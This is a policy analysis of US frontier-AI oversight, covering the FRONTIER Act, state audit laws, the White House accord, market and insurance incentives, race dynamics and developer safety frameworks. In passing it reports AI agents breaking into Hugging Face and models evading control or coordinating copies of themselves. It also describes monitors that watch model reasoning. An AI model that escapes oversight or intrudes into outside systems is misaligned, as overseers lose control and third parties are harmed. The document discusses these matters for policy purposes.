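The process would start with a provisional order, which would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the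 order.

A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's October draft, by contrast, would require Commerce to persuade a court before suspending anything.

The power can be used quickly, but it covers a narrow set of dangers. The threatened incident would have to involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. It would also have to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Harm from separate incidents would not be added together. An agent that did $200,000 of damage at each of 10,000 companies would cause $2 billion of harm,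 but if these were separate incidents, none would come close to the threshold.

These orders would become the federal government's only way to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls to restrict a model, as they did with Anthropic's models in June, unless they could give a different reason.

Breaking the reporting or assessment rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer that ignored a final order for its full 90 days could owe $900 million for a single continuing violation. The difference in penalties fits the bill's general approach, which uses audits to gather information and reserves the harshest punishment for violating emergency orders.

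### What would happen to state laws

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. The word "new" makes the scope of the ban less clear than the sponsors may have intended, because a state could argue that its existing obligations should survive.

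Under the FRONTIER Act, states could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. But they could not require an outside auditor's approval before release because of catastrophic risk. This would rule out the stricter regime some advocates want in California, which would require an independent audit before each release. The Act would also not create a federal check that developers must pass before release.

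The bill's timing could also leave a gap, because the override has no delayed start date but developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks and arrange their first annual audits. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the IVO requirement would begin no earlier than a year after Commerce licensed an organisation with the capacity to do the work. The first continuing assessments might therefore be about 18 months away, or longer if no suitable organisation applied. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned about such a gap in OpenAI's blueprint, noting that SB 53 is already in force. The easiest fix would be to start the override only once the federal audits were operating.

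### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reported that the draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards.

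The July bill drops most of those subjects and splits the auditing between an annual compliance check and the IVO's continuing assessment of whether a very large developer is doing enough. The biggest companies would still face regular outside scrutiny, since the IVO must report at least every six months. The test of acceptable risk uses a term that already appeared in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026).

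The override of state law changed more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the original as a three-year ban on state regulation of AI development. The July version covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, the institute Brundage founded, praised the narrower override and strong auditing provisions but asked for further improvements. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations, also supports the bill.

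According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have given CAISI permanent legal status. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI and instead creates a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It therefore leaves out the mandatory pre-release government evaluation that OpenAI had proposed.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. In September, LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only its introduction on 23 July and its referral the same day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

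### Audits and disclosure in the states

For now, the binding American rules are state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three states that have enacted oversight of frontier developers: California, New York and Illinois. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes furthest on auditing, because SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

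California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no such requirement. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. These duties help outsiders notice a careless developer, but the law does not require an independent check of what the developer discloses.

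New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. This fits the wider pattern in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which found that states had enacted modest rules that mirror industry practice while the strictest proposals failed.

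Other state bills deal with the auditors. As introduced, California's SB 813 would have let the state certify private bodies to assess developers, and given developers that passed some protection from lawsuits. Virginia's HB 797 also uses independent verification organisations. California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct, but would not require any developer to hire one. A register could make a lenient auditor easier to identify, but would do little about a developer that had never been audited.

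| Law or proposal | Who gets an outside audit | How often | Against what | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Large frontier developers | Yearly, plus a CAISI evaluation before release for the most capable models | Safety rules and the developer's own framework | No |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developers that spent at least $1 billion and earned over $50 million in three years | Yearly | The developer's own framework | Only in an emergency |
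| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Developers that spent at least $10 billion and earned over $5 billion in three years | Reports at least every six months | Whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Only in an emergency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly | The developer's own framework | No |
| California SB 53 | No one | No audit required | No audit required | No |
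| New York RAISE Act | No one | No audit required | No audit required | No |

### An agent released two weeks after an audit

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is fully in force and an auditor signs a very large developer's annual report on 1 June. On 15 June the developer releases an agent that can run code on customers' servers and is built on a new model that the auditor never examined.

Before releasing a model, the developer must have a current registration with Commerce and must have followed its own framework, including the procedure for deciding whether to release. By the time of release, it must publish its transparency report, with the results of its risk assessments, and it must not knowingly mislead readers in that report. It does not need to wait for a new audit or ask anyone's permission.

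The IVO can request information at any time, but the bill does not require the developer to tell it about a release in advance. An IVO with staff inside the company would probably know anyway, but one that visited less often might first learn about the agent from the transparency report, on the same day customers do.

If the developer built the agent by adding tools to an existing model, it might not need a new report. That would depend on whether the tools counted as a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how the model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Commerce would have to write the detailed criteria, which could be among the most important rules for agents because new tools can make an old model much more dangerous. If another company added the tools and sold the agent, it would have none of these duties unless it had trained a frontier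 model itself.

The next annual audit could be almost a year after the release, though the IVO would act sooner. If it concluded on 1 July that the agent had invalidated its last favourable assessment, it would have to send Commerce and the developer a supplemental report by 8 July. If it considered a catastrophe imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary by 4 July, and a provisional order could follow that day, when the agent would have been on sale for nearly three weeks.

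OpenAI's blueprint would treat this case more strictly than the bill that OpenAI partly supports. If the model were among the most capable, the developer would have to submit it to CAISI and wait until the evaluation was finished or the deadline passed. The developer could still release the agent after a bad result, but customers could read CAISI's findings first. Illinois's annual audit would not delay the release.

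Supporters of regular audits could reasonably say that the timing in this example helps their case, because the auditor has just confirmed that the developer follows its testing procedures, and the new agent went through them. This is fairly reassuring if the agent resembles earlier ones, but much less so if it can do something the framework did not anticipate, such as coordinating thousands of copies of itself. In that case, the developer could follow every procedure without testing for the danger.

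Congress could reduce this problem without giving the auditor a veto. For example, it could require very large developers to give their IVO two weeks' notice of a release, along with access to the agent and a list of changes. The IVO would not have time for a full audit, but it could check whether the framework covered the new abilities. If it found an imminent danger, it could refer the agent to Commerce before the release.

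## The case for voluntary checks and market discipline

A third camp would let companies decide whether to have outside checks. Its supporters accept that agents will sometimes cause harm, but they expect companies to prevent most of it out of self-interest, because customers leave companies whose agents harm them and insurers charge careless companies more. They think a law requiring companies to wait for an audit would delay releases a lot without making agents much safer.

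Relying on voluntary checks is broadly the policy of the US government. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," President Donald Trump told reporters in September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### What customers can punish

A company whose agent wipes a clinic's records will probably lose that clinic and other customers that hear about it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, goes further: "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" (quoted by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

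Developers sometimes hold back. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and Altman said the next day that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". Investors can also press developers to be cautious, and Anthropic warned them in the prospectus for its share sale that its models' autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm".

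But customers can punish only the harm they notice and care about, and a patient who loses an appointment has no contract to cancel. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that the American people bear the harm from developers' unsafe decisions, and that only liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce it.

Customers also find it hard to compare agents before buying. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a business that tries it on 100 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing the mistake.

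### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to work out when the profit motive leads companies to spend on safety. In the paper's main example, competing travel agencies rent the same language model from one provider to run a customer chatbot. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes misbehaves, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice. When it does, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, so its only reason to make the model safer is that agencies will pay more for it.

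The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot, and finally the agencies compete for customers. The provider and the agencies all try to maximise profit.

An agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/S^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how expensive the remaining errors are, S is the total amount of useful safety training, and β is how fast errors fall as training increases. S equals k + n^ρ, where k is the number of training examples the agency adds and n is the number the provider used. Since ρ is between 0 and 1, the provider's general examples are worth less than the agency's own. If ρ is ½, for example, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 from the agency.

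Each agency adds training until another example would cost more than it saves. Suppose it reaches that point when S, the combined value of the provider's and the agency's training, is 400. If the provider's training is worth 100, the agency adds 300. If the provider does four times as much, its training is worth 200 and the agency adds only 200, so the total is still 400. The provider's extra spending makes the chatbot safer only if the provider's training alone is worth more than 400.

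Competition makes each agency do more safety training than would maximize the industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. A cartel would ignore this benefit, because one agency's gain would be another's loss. With five agencies, β equal to 1, and moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply about 53% more total safety training than a cartel would choose.

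However, a market with more competitors is not necessarily safer. With the same values, going from two agencies to five reduces the safety training behind each chatbot by about 17%, because each agency sells less and so gains less from reducing its errors.

The provider may spend too little on training even to maximise the industry's own profit, because its training helps every agency at once but it gets only part of the benefit through higher fees. Suppose it charges a subscription, has half the bargaining power, and ρ is ½. While the agencies are still adding training of their own, it will do only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each one bargains alone. This is a problem for supporters of voluntary checks, because the provider in the model corresponds to the developer that an audit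 would examine.

### Audits, fines and subsidies in the model

An audit that made the provider meet a minimum standard would never reduce safety in this model, but it might not increase it either. In the example above, a minimum worth 300 would lead the agencies to cut their own training to 100. The minimum would have to be worth more than 400 to make the chatbot safer. A lower minimum could still raise the industry's total profit if it were not too strict, because the provider would do once what each agency otherwise does separately.

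The government could instead set a minimum safety level for the finished chatbot, which would make the chatbot safer whenever that level was higher than the agencies would have reached anyway. If either rule were too strict, agencies might stop using the model or the provider might leave the market.

Fines make errors more expensive. If β is 1 and the agencies are still adding training, fines that quadruple b double the total safety training. The fines also reduce profits, which could slow adoption. Subsidies increase safety and profits, but the government has to pay for them. It should subsidise the agencies if they are adding training, and the provider if they are not. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the same companies could cover part of the cost.

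The most important assumption behind these results is that someone in the supply chain pays for an accident. If an agent harms a stranger who never finds out which company was responsible, the harm adds nothing to b. Tsoy's measure of market welfare also leaves out the direct harm to consumers, though an extension of the model includes it.

The model covers fairly minor errors that decline predictably with more training. It excludes catastrophes, which are the main reason people want release gates. It also assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI does not let one of them drive out the rest, and that the government can enforce its rules perfectly. Most importantly for this debate, the main version has only one provider. The competition that increases safety spending is between businesses that use that provider's AI, so the result offers little evidence about a race between OpenAI and Anthropic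 to release an agent first.

### How insurance could reward careful sellers

Insurance can make a seller pay for carelessness before it causes harm. Suppose an agent that makes payments without approval has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim, an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If requiring approval for payments above $200 reduces the chance to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $25,000. An insurer could reduce the annual premium by about $75,000, and the seller would add the approval step if it cost less than that. The insurer would have to check that the step worked, so it would have a reason to audit the agent.

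Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance reduces harm. Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, make it pay the first part of any loss, or fund safety research. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to be careful when someone else pays for its accidents. Insurers have sometimes made things worse by charging too little to win customers, or by encouraging companies to comply superficially and hide information. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh these effects.

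Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the product's users. The market already gives sellers more reason to prevent smaller accidents and those that hurt customers. But a start-up with $2 million in assets that causes $50 million in damage can lose only the $2 million, so it has little reason to worry about the rest. If it had to insure against the full $50 million, its premium would reflect the whole risk.

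But insurers usually exclude catastrophes, and Trout does not expect them to start covering AI catastrophes on their own. Trout suggests that governments require the leading developers to buy this cover, ideally from a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but did not fund the study. The proposal makes a good case for insurance, but because the cover would be compulsory, it gives little support to leaving safety to voluntary action.

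Some insurers now cover ordinary accidents involving AI, while others can now exclude them. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, produced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A business whose agent injures someone or damages property may therefore be covered under one policy and not under another. If insurers exclude the harm, they can't reward careful sellers with lower premiums.

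### Learning from use

Supporters of early release also argue that customers find faults that auditors miss. OpenAI argued in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that learning from real-world use is "a critical component" of making AI systems safer.

Customers can reveal rare faults that testers would probably miss before release. Fifty testers who each try 100 tasks a day for 30 days will cover 150,000 tasks. If a fault occurs once in a million tasks, they have about a 14% chance of finding it. A million customers who each give the agent five tasks a day will encounter it about five times on the first day. Automated tests can cover far more tasks than human testers, but only in situations that somebody thought to simulate.

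But those five customers, or people near them, suffer the harm, and a later fix cannot always undo it. Learning from use also depends on people reporting what went wrong, and an agent's victims may not know that an agent was involved.

A developer can reduce the risk by releasing a model to a small group first. In June, for example, Anthropic gave 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to its unreleased Mythos model so they could strengthen their computer systems, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). This is a sensible middle course, but someone still has to decide when the model is safe enough for general release.

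### Large companies and foreign rivals

Another objection to mandatory audits is that they favour large companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" that was hurting start-ups. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 10% to 20% of annual revenue for a start-up with revenue of $3 million, but at most 0.006% for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

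This would be a strong argument against auditing every developer, but the main American proposals exempt small ones. An audit may even help a smaller company. A hospital, for example, might trust a famous developer because of its name but want independent evidence before buying from a newcomer.

Voluntary schemes can favour large companies too. The six companies in the September accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and start-ups that did not sign may have little influence over them.

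Trump also argues that restrictions would help China, in a race with no "second place". "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said on the day of the accord. Amodei, by contrast, thinks the American lead leaves time for precautions.

### The June executive order

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies set a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model".

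Under the White House executive order on frontier AI, developers can choose to find out whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, so the review may end well before the public can use the model. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can skip the review without breaking any rule in the order, or release its model despite a bad result.

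An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but changed his mind after talking to Sacks, who had left the administration in March. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on the most powerful models, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favoured the voluntary approach that Trump eventually chose. Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Democratic Senator Mark Warner also welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Newsday).

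The review deals with cyberattacks, so it might miss an agent that was bad at hacking but prone to deleting customers' files. Market discipline also requires buyers to know which products are risky, and they cannot learn this from a confidential review under unpublished rules. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework for the reviews.

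The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, were informally reporting to a White House office. The order also promised no licensing, yet the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days later.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. The text is under 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

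*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and after release, and that stop them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the auditor's reports.

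Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, but a bank's supervisor can also fine it or restrict its business. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", names no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that failed to comply, and pointed out that an audit does not by itself stop an incident. But he thought that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially when demands for regulation are growing. A company that publicly promises an audit and then avoids one gives its critics an easy argument for a law. According to the accord, governments may eventually turn its steps into laws or regulations.

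Public distrust makes that threat more credible. A September Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed some with the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

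| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; appoint an auditor from outside; publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls; try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

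The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. If a company gave its auditor a year and released a new version of its agent every six weeks, it could release eight versions before the audit ended. None of the listed commitments requires a company to delay a release or publish the auditor's findings.

The auditor may also start work before there are standards to audit against, because each company sets its own minimum standards, which are due a month later. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the "critical areas" the controls must cover remain undefined, and that there is no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. A strict company and a lax one could therefore both report meeting every deadline.

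The companies have also not agreed to any penalty for missing a date. In October the task force warned developers that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. That gives it 12 days after the last deadline to consider whether the companies kept their promises.

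## Does competition shorten safety checks?

People who want release gates say that competition makes developers hurry their safety checks. People who prefer voluntary checks say it makes developers careful, because accidents drive customers to rivals. Either can happen, depending on how much business a developer wins by releasing first, how much an accident would hurt it, and whether buyers can tell which agents were properly checked.

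### Two developers and a six-week check

Suppose developers A and B each have an agent ready, and a proper check takes six weeks. If they release at the same time, each earns $100 million. If only one skips the check, it releases first and takes $50 million of business from the other. Skipping the check also leads to accidents that cost the developer $20 million on average. The table gives A's profit and then B's, in millions of dollars.

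| | B waits for the check | B skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits for the check** | 100, 100 | 50, 130 |
| **A skips the check** | 130, 50 | 80, 80 |

Company A earns more by skipping the check whether company B skips it or waits. If B waits, A earns $130 million instead of $100 million, and if B skips, A earns $80 million instead of $50 million. B is in the same position. Both therefore skip the check and earn $80 million each, although both would have earned $100 million by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the leading developers. This outcome can occur even if neither company is reckless or underestimates the danger.

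The developers might do better if they expect to compete repeatedly. Suppose each waits for its checks before releasing, but stops waiting permanently once the other skips one. Skipping gains a developer $30 million now but costs it $20 million in every later round. Waiting is the better choice if the developer values each round at least 60% as much as the one before. A developer that expected the next release to decide the whole market would value later rounds much less than that. The threat of retaliation also works only if each developer can find out whether the other did its checks, which an outside auditor could tell them.

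A large lead can have the same effect. If A's agent is so much better than B's that a six-week head start would shift only $10 million of business, skipping the check would gain A $10 million and cost it $20 million, so A runs the check. Skipping would also be unprofitable for either developer if customers knew which agent had skipped the check and spent $35 million less on that agent.

The $20 million covers only accidents the developer pays for. If an unchecked agent did another $100 million of damage to strangers who never received compensation, the numbers in the table would stay the same and both developers would still skip the check.

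### A race between paid volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Volunteers played online in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose "safe" or "unsafe" at the same time. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

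At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Under these rules, players have a strong incentive to choose unsafe even when the maximum risk is 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe would each earn 59 units, while two who always chose unsafe could each expect only about 7. But against a rival who always chose safe, a player could win the whole prize with a single unsafe move, at a 10% risk of losing it.

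Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The results did not support the researchers' preregistered predictions that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose the unsafe option.

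The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high when the rival's last move had been unsafe. This fits the idea that one developer's haste could spread to others.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this effect barely passed the usual statistical test in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and failed it in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, among players whose own last move was unsafe, those in front were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

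The experiment also cannot show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival. To test that, the researchers would have needed a group that developed the same technology without a rival.

### The same race between language models

Fernández Domingos and Han later joined a larger group that had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports 60 sequences of play from each of seven models. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for the human players.

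The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

Some models may also choose without understanding the game. In the researchers' tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out how a round would change the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. These results would matter to a company considering whether to let a model make strategic decisions, but they offer almost no evidence about what executives would do.

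### How far the game resembles a company

Pham and colleagues say that the game does not fully model a real AI company. A developer has more options than "safe" and "unsafe". It can run half of a check, hire more testers, switch off a risky feature or release the agent to 50 customers first. Its lawyers and engineers can object, and it has a reputation to protect. These differences could make a company more careful than an anonymous volunteer with a few pounds at stake.

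But a setback in the game destroys only the winner's own earnings, while much of the harm from an agent may fall on other people. A company might therefore take risks that a volunteer would avoid. Players in the game also know exactly how much risk each choice adds, whereas a developer deciding whether to cut a test from six weeks to three has to guess.

Many specialists nevertheless consider competition a serious danger. In late 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competitive races between developers or states tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest severity rating, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts put the chance that such races would cause a catastrophe within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage) at 16.6% if companies and governments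 carried on as before, and at 10% or less if they took practical precautions. These ratings and estimates are opinions based on little data.

### Testing times at OpenAI

The best-known evidence that a developer has shortened its checks is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its most powerful models. Some testers had about six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals.

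Efficiency alone probably does not explain a drop in testing time as large as months to days. Still, a shorter test is not always worse, since software can now run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. The safety framework that OpenAI published shortly after these reports included automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

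In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found similarly short tests across the leading developers, so the practice was not confined to one spring. This does not prove that competition was the cause. Developers also release models more often than they did in 2023, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation. However, competition is one reason they release so often.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

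The developers' own policies offer more direct evidence, because in them the companies state that a rival's behaviour can change how careful they will be. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out what the company must do when a model reaches certain levels of danger. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

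OpenAI attached four conditions to this: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still singled out the clause. The conditions make the clause harder to abuse, and the public announcement should at least let outsiders know when OpenAI has used it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the other three. On 28 May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its safety policy.

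Anthropic changed course more sharply. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this approach with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every leading developer does and one that slowed down alone would fall behind.

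Anthropic warned in its new policy that one developer pausing while others pressed on without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had told Time magazine it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

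The original promise was also less firm than many people thought. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite points out that earlier versions already let the company drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

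The same rewrite that dropped Anthropic's promise to stop also introduced regular risk reports and rules for outside review, so some checks became more systematic. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most advanced models. That reasoning is sound, but any developer can use it, including one that wants an excuse. If each company's caution depends on the others', one careless company can lower standards at all of them.

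### OpenAI's Astra pause

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best-documented case of a developer slowing down while a rival carried on. The slowdown began shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements |
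| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "critical" and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited group of organisations |

A "critical" model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out having such a model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level. So the framework helped slow OpenAI down, although it also allows OpenAI to relax its standards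 because of a rival.

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers better and extend the monitoring of its models, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors now check models' reasoning and actions during training and tests that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It said the security work as a whole had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

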